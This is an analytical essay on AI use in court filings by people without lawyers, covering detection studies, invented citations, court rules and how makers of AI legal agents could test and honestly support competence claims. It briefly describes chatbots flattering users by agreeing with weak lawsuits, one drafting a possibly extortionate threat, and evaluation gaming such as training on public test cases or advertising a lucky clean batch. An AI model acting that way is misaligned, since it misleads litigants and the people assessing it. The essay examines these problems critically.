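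Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring doubt, checking and reliance separately, which this experiment could do. Researchers would ask people whether they thought a lawyer had reviewed the draft, and record whether they called the number or opened the court's rules, and what they filed. If a warning cut the share of people acting on a wrong deadline from 60% to 50%, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

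If the prominent warning corrected people's beliefs and helped them reject bad advice without making them reject good advice, regulators would have grounds to rely on it. If only the specific warning worked, Colorado's required acknowledgement would come too early, before the user has anything to check. If neither worked, disclaimers would mainly protect companies, and regulators would have to look at the advice itself.

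The FTC's test also protects a significant minority of consumers, so if a warning worked for 80% of people but the other 20% still thought a lawyer had read their draft, the claim might be unlawful.

Volunteers in an experiment know they will not lose their homes, so companies should repeat the test with real users. A company could do this without giving anyone bad advice, by showing different users different warnings beside each deadline and counting how many confirm the date with the court. With a few thousand users, it could have an answer within months.

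## What AI-assisted cases look like in court

Many people have already filed AI-written papers in court. One recent study flagged AI writing in 18% of a sample of federal complaints that included lawyers' work. Another covered only people without lawyers and estimated 13.9%. Kalish merged these results in October 2026, writing that the two studies had found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of self-represented litigants' filings.

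### Detecting AI in complaints

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) drew 200 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, but 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the true figure for early 2026 could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%, but chance cannot explain such a steep rise.

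The complaints came from a public archive of court documents that lawyers, journalists and researchers add to as they download them, so it underrepresents complaints from people without lawyers. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, the share of AI-assisted complaints is higher across all complaints than in the archive.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark behind Pangram's reputation did not include legal text. It adds that AI detectors often wrongly flag writing by people who use English as a second language, and that paraphrasing can hide AI text from detectors. Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely answers the first objection. That result doesn't settle the concern about second-language writers, because few of those complaints came from people without lawyers.

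The second study is *The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami. It covers 12,842 complaints that people without lawyers filed in federal court between the 2018 and 2025 fiscal years, in civil rights cases and a broad group of claims under other federal statutes. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI systems overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the earlier rate of high scores from the later one. The difference was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3 points among those on court forms.

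This method is better at estimating how common AI writing has become than at identifying who used AI. It presumably flags some complaints written without AI, and it would probably miss a plaintiff who took ChatGPT's advice but wrote the complaint unaided.

State courts hear over 90% of American cases, and AI may be more common there than in federal courts. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026.

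### More plaintiffs, and more paper

People without lawyers took part in about 11% of federal civil cases from 2005 to 2022, excluding prisoners' cases. Shah and Levy found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, when there were 41,490 such cases, compared with a long-run average of 23,210. The increase is concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing the complaint. It hardly appears in patent or product liability cases.

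Nearly all the growth came from people who started lawsuits. The number of plaintiffs without lawyers roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Most defendants who lose by default are in state courts, so we can learn little about them from the federal figures.

AI may not be the only cause of the growth. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told MLex that filings by people without lawyers also rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession, and that consumer debt has been rising again. Georgetown Law points out that federal agencies cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which may have led more people to sue for themselves. But the 2025 total was 79% above the long-run average, a much bigger increase than the one around the recession.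 More unpaid debt would also be expected to produce more defendants, but there were fewer. AI probably explains a good part of the growth, though nobody can say how much.

Each case also generates more work. In the first 180 days of a case involving someone without a lawyer, the court's record used to gain an average of 16.9 entries, such as motions, responses and orders. By mid-2025 the average was 23.3. In cases with lawyers on both sides, it rose from 18.2 to 22.5, probably because lawyers use AI too.

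### Polished complaints and poor results

Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that people had written freely since ChatGPT's release, according to whether the method flagged them.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Closed cases that ended in dismissal | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Closed cases that ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
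| Plaintiff's wins among judgments for either side | 6.4% (3 of 47) | 8.4% (28 of 333) |

The flagged complaints look more like a lawyer's work but do worse. The difference in wins is too small to mean anything, but the differences in dismissals and early endings are probably not due to chance. Federal judges want a complaint to set out facts that make the claim plausible, and a chatbot can supply citations more easily than facts its user has not mentioned. Cohen-Sasson also told MLex that AI removes two filters that used to stop weak cases, because people no longer have to struggle through the drafting and a chatbot tends to agree with them where a lawyer might have advised against suing.

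The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. AI writing became more common every year, so the flagged cases tend to be newer. Many new cases are still open, and those that have closed are the ones that ended quickly, often by dismissal.

Shah and Levy avoided this problem by counting only what happened within 180 days of filing. By that measure, outcomes for people without lawyers barely changed. Judges dismissed about 60% of the resolved cases before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and wins stayed below 1%. Plaintiffs without lawyers were already losing 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

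The percentage of cases that settle stayed stable while the number of cases grew, so settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Some of the extra settlements may be fair payments to people who could not have sued before, and others may be small sums that companies paid to end weak cases. Court records rarely show the terms, so it is hard to tell how many are of each kind.

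Results vary from case to case. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before he and his son used AI to sue four universities for racial discrimination in admissions. Zhong, who speaks English as a second language, has defeated part of a motion to dismiss one of the suits. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer in Ohio, described an opponent who filed five or six very long amended complaints that he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski believes she would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

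Nobody seems to have compared how often defendants with and without AI file an answer, settle or lose by default.

### Invented cases

Chatbots sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris who keeps the main database of rulings about such material. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy of the database downloaded on 12 October 2026, which listed 2,184 rulings worldwide, 1,492 of them American. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of the American rulings (59%) and lawyers for 587.

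The database covers rulings in which a judge found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Many of these rulings contain only a warning, although the database is often mistaken for a list of punishments. It cannot show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many invented cases went unnoticed.

Other countries have similar lists. A search reported by Law360 Canada found 111 Canadian decisions involving invented cases between 2024 and March 2026. In 87 of them (78.4%), the invented cases came from people without lawyers. Fifty-four of the decisions did not identify the false citations, so readers cannot check them. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October.

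Lawyers make the same mistake, and more of them are getting caught. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and believed its answer that it was. A tenant is unlikely to question an answer that a lawyer believed.

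In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), Jonathan Karlen represented himself in a Missouri appeal over unpaid wages, and 22 of the 24 cases in his brief did not exist. He said that he had paid an online consultant who claimed to be a California lawyer, at less than 1% of the price of hiring one, and had not known that the consultant would use AI. The court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal fees. Both the FTC and the licensing bodies pursue false claims to hold a licence, like the consultant's, but in this case the penalties fell on the customer.

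In 2023, a British tribunal was gentler with Felicity Harber, who contested a tax penalty of about £3,265. She cited nine decisions that supported her case, all invented, and said a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied them. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were false and did not know how to check. It did not punish her for them, but she lost the appeal.

Many American judges are lenient too. Charlotin lists no sanction against Jeremie Montgomery, who sued the AFL-CIO in a Tennessee federal court without a lawyer and cited three invented cases. According to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, American judges fined at least 24 people without lawyers over their use of AI between mid-2023 and March 2026. One plaintiff had to pay $66,000 in legal fees. By October 2026, Vaquill had counted 158 entries with a fine or fee award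 against lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was just over $110,000.

### Who pays for a bad filing

A fine is usually a smaller risk to the person who files than damage to their case. Someone whose brief contains invented cases may lose an argument that real cases would have supported, and a judge who has caught one false citation may doubt the rest of the file. Karlen lost his appeal and had to pay $10,000, and Tyminski's opponent may have lost a good claim without being fined.

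Each side in an American case normally pays its own costs, so opponents pay their lawyers to read and answer every filing. The $66,000 award covered less than a third of the $210,000 or more that the plaintiff's opponents had requested. Nippon Life says it spent about $300,000 answering Graciela Dela Torre's filings. A large company can afford that, but a small landlord may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost. In 1,081 federal cases in the 2025 fiscal year, neither side had a lawyer. An opponent without a lawyer is unlikely to notice a false citation, so the judge may be the only person able to catch it.

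In Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, Vera Scanlon, a magistrate judge in New York, says that people without lawyers now file better complaints and better-informed responses. But she also recalls a brief that seemed sensible until she found that the cases it cited did not exist. Judges' time is limited because only Congress can add federal judgeships, and Patrick Schiltz, a federal judge in Minnesota, wrote when dismissing one suit that "a litigant cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court". So far the extra work hasn't visibly slowed the courts. About the same share of cases involving people without lawyers ends within 180 days as before the pandemic.

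Georgetown Law objects to calling people without lawyers a burden and cites evidence that companies use AI to file debt suits in bulk. That is a fair point about where court caseloads come from, but suits that end in default take little of a judge's time.

The companies that supply the AI pay nothing in any of these cases and are usually not identified. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 117 name a tool. For someone without a lawyer, the database may record only that AI use was "implied", as it does for one January 2026 complaint in Florida. A regulator could not learn from these rulings which legal apps invent cases. Judges could help by asking which product the person used and recording the answer.

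### What courts are doing

The Fifth Circuit considered a rule that would have required lawyers and people without lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). It decided against the rule. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration when a document contains AI-generated text, but Law360 Canada objects that disclosing AI use is not the same as checking the result.

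A federal judge in Maine required a litigant to confirm every citation. Rules like this address the actual problem, but they are harder to follow for people without lawyers, since lawyers usually have a paid research database. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that let anyone check a filing against court records. But checking that a case exists is easier than checking that a filing describes it accurately. In a British immigration case from November 2025, Charlotin lists one invented case and four real ones that the lawyer had misrepresented. Someone without legal training would struggle to spot the misrepresentations.

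Nobody appears to have measured whether these rules discourage people without lawyers from filing. If courts began screening filings with AI detectors, the false alarms would probably affect people who write in English as a second language the most. Cohen-Sasson argues against banning AI for people who represent themselves, because a ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt the people AI helps. A court could more usefully run every citation through a checker when a filing arrives and give the person a week to correct the false ones. That would save the opponent and the judge some work and limit the consequences of an honest mistake.

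Colorado is preparing guidance for the public as well as for lawyers and judges. Berkenkotter and Lipinsky de Orlov (2026), in *The Legal Technology Advisory Committee*, describe a state supreme court committee with a subgroup on people who represent themselves. Its first recommendations were due by 1 October 2026.

Courts are also building their own AI tools. Alaska's court system developed a chatbot that answers questions about dealing with a dead person's estate, using only the court's documents. The project was supposed to take three months but took more than a year, partly because the developers kept finding errors. In testing, for example, the chatbot suggested seeking help from the alumni of a law school in Alaska, which has no law school. A private company under pressure to launch might have released it sooner.

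The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford on a tool that helps staff check debt collectors' claims. In preliminary tests, reviewers who used it made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time, according to Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

### What court records leave out

People who file AI-written complaints are more often new to court than other people without lawyers, and some, like Zhong, turned to AI after lawyers had refused their cases. If lawyers tend to turn down weak or difficult cases, AI users would lose more often even if the AI improved every complaint. The flagged complaints are also mostly those that kept the chatbot's style, so someone who used AI carefully, to find the right form or test an argument, probably counts as unflagged. Careless use could therefore explain part of the gap in dismissals.

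Linked records from state courts would answer some of this. Researchers could link the text of each filing to what later happened in the case, including any default judgment or wage garnishment. They could then compare people sued by the same collector in the same county and month. Courts could add an optional question to the answer form about whether the person had used AI, and which product. Lawyers could also grade the cases without knowing who had used AI, which could show whether AI users had started with weaker ones.

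With users' consent, a company could give researchers its users' case numbers, which would let them see what happened to everyone who used the product, not only those who wrote a good review. Gradual launches could also allow fairer comparisons. Courtroom5's deadline calculator covered only 15 states at first, so researchers could compare missed deadlines among its users in those states with missed deadlines among its users elsewhere. Both groups would have chosen the same app, which removes much of the difference between people who use AI and people who don't. The researchers would still have to check that the two groups had missed deadlines equally often before the calculator existed.

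## What evidence an honest claim of competence needs

A company can't wait for years of linked court records before it describes its product. Under the FTC's order, DoNotPay needs "competent and reliable evidence" before it claims a product works like a professional. Whether anyone could produce such evidence about a contested case depends on which part of the case the claim covers.

Some parts of a legal dispute have answers that nearly all lawyers would accept, such as whether a deadline is right, whether a cited case exists, and whether the answer to a lawsuit reached the correct court. Whether a debtor should take an offer of $900 has no such answer. Drozdov and colleagues limited their research benchmark to questions with objective answers, which excluded strategy, negotiation and advising clients. Even so, the lawyers who graded a sample agreed on only 83.4% of the individual points.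 A score for strategy would depend even more on who graded it.

Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argues in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) that people need to know how often a tool fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice. Studies of legal AI mostly measure how often it fails. For people without a lawyer, the chance of noticing a failure may matter most. Anyone can look up a cited case, but nothing in a document points to a defence that it leaves out, and Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to do the work again. A fair test would therefore have lawyers list the available defences before they see the agent's draft.

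The legal profession has already measured software this way in large lawsuits, where programs sort millions of documents into relevant and irrelevant and reviewers check a sample. Courts have accepted the resulting error rates for over a decade. The same statistics seem usable for AI-written documents, though Williams doubts this because each document is unique. Every answer to a debt lawsuit is different, but researchers can still count how many miss their deadlines.

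### What the claim has to specify

A hypothetical company sells an AI agent for answering debt-collection suits. Its claim that "our AI handles debt lawsuits" is too vague to test. The company would have to settle six things before it could support a claim.

| Element | What the slogan leaves open | A version the company could test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the agent drafts, files or negotiates | Works out the deadline and drafts the answer |
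| Place | Which court's rules it knows | County courts in one state |
| User | Who can operate it | People without a lawyer, using photos of their own court papers |
| Comparator | Better than what | The court's form and instructions |
| Version | Whether anyone has tested the current release | Release 4.2, tested in September 2026 |
| Severity | Which mistakes count | Missed deadlines and omitted defences, counted separately |

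Even for a simple task such as calculating a deadline, an agent's record in one state doesn't show that it is competent in another. In New York's main trial court, a defendant generally has 20 days to answer after receiving the papers in person and 30 days after most other kinds of delivery, and other states have different rules. Some participants in workshops held by Bednarz and colleagues wanted a tool that works well in one state to face fewer hurdles in the next. That is reasonable for the way an agent interviews people, but not for the way it calculates deadlines.

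The type of user can change the result just as much. A tester who types in the correct delivery date will get a more accurate deadline than a defendant who found the papers under the door and isn't sure when they arrived. If the company tests only with complete facts, it can truthfully claim only that the agent works for people who supply complete facts.

How good the agent has to be depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a sound answer leaves a defendant $800 better off than defaulting, and a bad one leaves them $400 worse off because it admits the debt. Compared with defaulting, the agent does more good than harm on average if it gets more than a third of its answers right. But if the defendant would otherwise have gone to a clinic that gets 95% right, the agent has to beat 95%. A claim that the agent is "better than no help" could therefore be true even if this second defendant should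 avoid it.

### Fifty clean cases

If a company tests its agent on 50 past lawsuits and the agent misses no deadlines, the company can truthfully report that result, but customers want to know how often the agent will miss deadlines in future. An agent that misses a deadline in one lawsuit out of 20, on average, would still have about an 8% chance of getting through all 50 without a miss.

Suppose a company's agent handles 50 cases without missing a deadline. The usual method is to ask how high the miss rate could be before that result became too unlikely to believe. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 50 clean cases is (1 − *p*)^50. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, so the company can say with 95% confidence only that its agent misses fewer than about 5.8% of deadlines. To claim a rate under 1%, it needs about 300 clean cases. Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives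 the approximate upper limit.

A single miss raises the limit considerably.

| Test cases | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

These figures hold only if the company chose the number of cases in advance and reported every test. If an agent that misses 5% of deadlines goes through ten separate batches of 50 cases, there is about a 55% chance that it will miss no deadlines in at least one batch, and the company could advertise that one. This is a good reason for the FTC's requirement that DoNotPay keep any test that casts doubt on its claims.

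The test cases also have to resemble those that customers will bring. Debt collectors file thousands of nearly identical complaints, so testing an agent on 300 suits from one collector could be little more than repeating one test 300 times.

Calculating the deadline is one of ten steps in the job. The agent also has to read the papers, identify the court, establish the delivery date, ask about past payments, check the age of the debt, choose the defences, draft the answer, file it and confirm that the court received it. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete about 60% of cases without an error. To complete 95% of cases without an error, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

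Errors probably aren't independent, because a confusing set of papers can cause several at once. Depending on how much the errors overlap, 95% accuracy on each step could mean that anywhere from 50% to 95% of cases have no errors. The company therefore has to test whole cases instead of multiplying the accuracy rates of separate steps.

### A high average with a fatal error

Suppose two agents each answer 100 lawsuits, and lawyers score every answer on a ten-point checklist. The first agent misspells the collector's name every time but gets everything else right, for an average of 90%. The second writes 92 perfect answers and sends eight otherwise correct ones to the wrong court, for an average of 99.2%. The second agent's company could advertise the higher score, although eight of its customers may have lost by default.

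The models in Drozdov and colleagues' benchmark had a milder version of this problem. They earned most of the points but often missed a crucial one. In 4.3% of attempts, the agent earned every point but cited a web address that was invalid or did not lead to the named authority.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%. It separately reports how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are. The idea comes from fields such as aviation, where the American target is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An agent that handles debt disputes isn't expected to meet that target, but its maker could publish the number of missed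 deadlines and omitted defences instead of an average.

Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task gets full marks for consistency, and one that succeeds half the time gets none. Drozdov and colleagues ran each question only once per model, so their scores can't show whether an agent would tell two defendants with identical papers different things. Other tests reword the request or change the format of dates, an obvious risk for a deadline calculator. Across 15 models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability, even as the models became more capable. They published in February 2026, so the latest models may do better.

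### When the agent changes

A company that builds its agent on someone else's model doesn't fully control how the agent behaves. According to Escher and colleagues, Anthropic's published principles in 2023 required its chatbots to choose the reply that least gave the impression of specific legal advice. The 2026 version compares the chatbot to a brilliant friend who has a lawyer's knowledge. Escher and colleagues link this change to Anthropic's newer model giving legal advice much more often. A debt company could measure how often its agent refers people to legal aid, switch to the newer model, and find that the figure is no longer accurate.

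Williams adds that a model's performance can change even when its name does not. The law changes too. If a legislature extends the time to answer from 20 days to 30, an unchanged agent starts giving wrong dates.

After an update, the company can run the 300 old cases again overnight and have a computer compare the deadlines, but lawyers would have to read the new drafts for missing defences. Until they finish, the company can keep customers on the old version or withdraw the claim. An honest advertisement might then read: "In September 2026 we tested release 4.2 on 300 recent debt suits from this state's county courts. It got every deadline right, so we expect fewer than 1 in 100 to be wrong. It left out a valid defence in 21 answers. We have not tested it with people who read little English."

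A defendant who read that paragraph would know to trust the date more than the list of defences, though few marketing departments would be happy with it.

### Who should run the tests

The company selling an agent knows it best and holds the records of its real conversations, but it also profits from a good test result. The FTC's standard allows a company to pay for its own tests as long as qualified people carry them out objectively. One safeguard would be to publish the test plan first, including the number of cases and what counts as an error, as medical researchers do for drug trials.

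Outside testers can look for problems that a company doesn't want to find. Escher and colleagues needed no AI company's permission for their audit, and the lawyers who read the transcripts noticed problems that an accuracy test would miss. One chatbot asked an immigrant about arrests and past removals, although the answers weren't protected as confidential. Another drafted a threat to report an insurer to the state's insurance department, which a lawyer said might count as extortion. But outside testers usually see only the system's output. Williams points out that they miss failures that don't show there, so the true failure rate may be higher than the one they measure.

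A regulator can demand records, but it rarely has the staff to test anything, as Utah's sandbox showed. Bednarz and colleagues suggest that a regulator considering a no-action letter, a promise not to take enforcement action over a particular product, could ask the company to describe the tool's scope, users, safeguards and complaints process. Asking for test results as well would add little to the regulator's work.

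Courts have the best test material because they hold records of thousands of real lawsuits with known deadlines. But they must stay neutral between collectors and debtors, and people could take a court's test as an endorsement. According to Williams, this could easily happen in New York, where the court system's approval of an AI tool for its staff means that the tool is technically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task.

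Without an agreed tester, people with little time for testing do it themselves. New York legal-aid organisations have guidance to establish their own error rates, and Williams mentions a judge who improvised experiments on an AI tool during a case. Nobody can compare the results, and each organisation starts from scratch.

Dividing the work would probably be best. Courts could supply recent cases with the names removed, an independent body could keep them secret and grade the answers, companies could pay a fee, and the regulator could decide which results are good enough. This arrangement would also keep the grader from depending on a single customer.

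### Certification and monitoring

Colorado has the most detailed recent proposals. The Legal Technology Advisory Committee's *Outline of Issues* (2026), a working paper from its subgroup on people who represent themselves, suggests that bar associations and legal-aid funders develop certification standards for legal AI. Developers would test a tool with its intended users before release and check whether people in acute distress can use it. Independent reviewers would audit accuracy before any major update, and a named lawyer could stop the release of a feature that failed. These proposals are not binding, and they would require much more of companies than Colorado's non-prosecution policy does.

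A certificate would be most useful if it were narrow. A librarian could tell when to recommend a tool "certified for answers to debt suits in Colorado county courts", but people might use a "certified legal AI" for a custody dispute. A broad certificate would also be harder to withdraw when one feature went wrong.

Tests before release can't cover everything users will do, so the outline also includes monitoring. Lawyers would regularly review a sample of the tool's answers to users, with larger samples for eviction and wage garnishment cases. Developers would track case results where possible, publish error rates, and contact users a mistake might have harmed.

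A small sample can easily miss an uncommon mistake. If a mistake affects one document in 100, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including an affected document, compared with 95% for a sample of 300. The company can find some failures without sampling. Where courts put case records online, it could look up every customer's case before the deadline and warn anyone whose answer hadn't arrived. That would cost little and help the person whose case was in danger as well as future customers.

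The Legal Technology Advisory Committee also cautions against adding so many warnings and checks that only sophisticated users benefit from a tool. Most of the proposals above avoid that problem by giving the work to the developer, but they make the tool more expensive to run.

### Claiming to equal a lawyer

The FTC's order allows a company to claim that its AI agent is as good as a lawyer if evidence supports the claim, but in Colorado a company that makes this claim loses its protection even if the claim is true.

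Proving that an agent answers debt suits as well as local lawyers do would be expensive. Suppose both make a serious mistake in 5% of their answers. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the agent's rate of serious mistakes is no more than two percentage points higher, the company would need about 1,470 cases answered by the agent and another 1,470 answered by lawyers. At an hour per answer and $200 an hour, the lawyers' drafting alone would cost nearly $300,000. Supporting a claim that the agent misses fewer than 1% of deadlines would take about a fifth as many agent cases and no comparison with lawyers.

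The result would show only that the agent's answers contain about as few serious mistakes as lawyers' answers do, so it would not fully support the slogan. A test of documents doesn't measure a lawyer's other responsibilities, which include going to the hearing, keeping the client's secrets and being loyal to the client.

The FTC's rule is better in principle, because it leaves companies free to publish true and useful comparisons. But nobody has to look at the evidence until after people have relied on the advertisement. Requiring companies to publish their tests before making a comparison would help. Colorado's ban blocks fewer true comparisons than it seems to, since so few companies could prove equality anyway. But Colorado should state that companies may still publish specific results, such as "no missed deadlines in 300 cases", along with the method behind them.

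### Cost, gaming and opponents who adapt

The strongest objection is that small non-profits can't afford this testing. Drozdov and colleagues needed about four hours of lawyers' time to write and check each test question. At that rate, 300 cases would take 1,200 hours, or $180,000 at $150 an hour. Testing only deadlines would take perhaps 50 hours, if someone can check each date in ten minutes. A charity could also claim less, for example "we tried this on 50 cases, and we don't know how often it fails", which is honest and costs almost nothing. Williams proposes shared test sets and software that organisations could run on their own files. These would spread the expense if a court or foundation paid to maintain them.

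The cost of testing becomes a more serious problem if a state requires full testing before a tool can launch, whatever its maker claims, because that could push charities' users back to general chatbots.

If test cases are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and inflate the agent's score. Drozdov and colleagues released only five of their 413 questions for this reason. Training on the test is easier to prevent with debt suits than with most legal problems, because collectors file new suits every day and the grader can use cases filed after the model was trained. An agent that accepts only the easiest 40% of cases will also look better than one that tries to help everyone. Referring someone to a lawyer may be the right decision, but the company should report how often its agent does so.

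It is hard to test how an agent will perform against opponents who learn its habits. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial conditions, and most legal tests do the same. A debt collector who meets the same agent in hundreds of cases may discover that it never follows up a request for documents, or that it always accepts 70% of the debt. The agent's average settlement could then get worse within months, even if neither the agent nor the law changed.

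Debt collectors can't change the court's calendar, so a tested claim about deadlines should stay valid until the rules or the software change. A claim about how much money the agent saves people needs a recent date and a tougher test, in which experienced collection lawyers study the agent for a few weeks and then negotiate against it.
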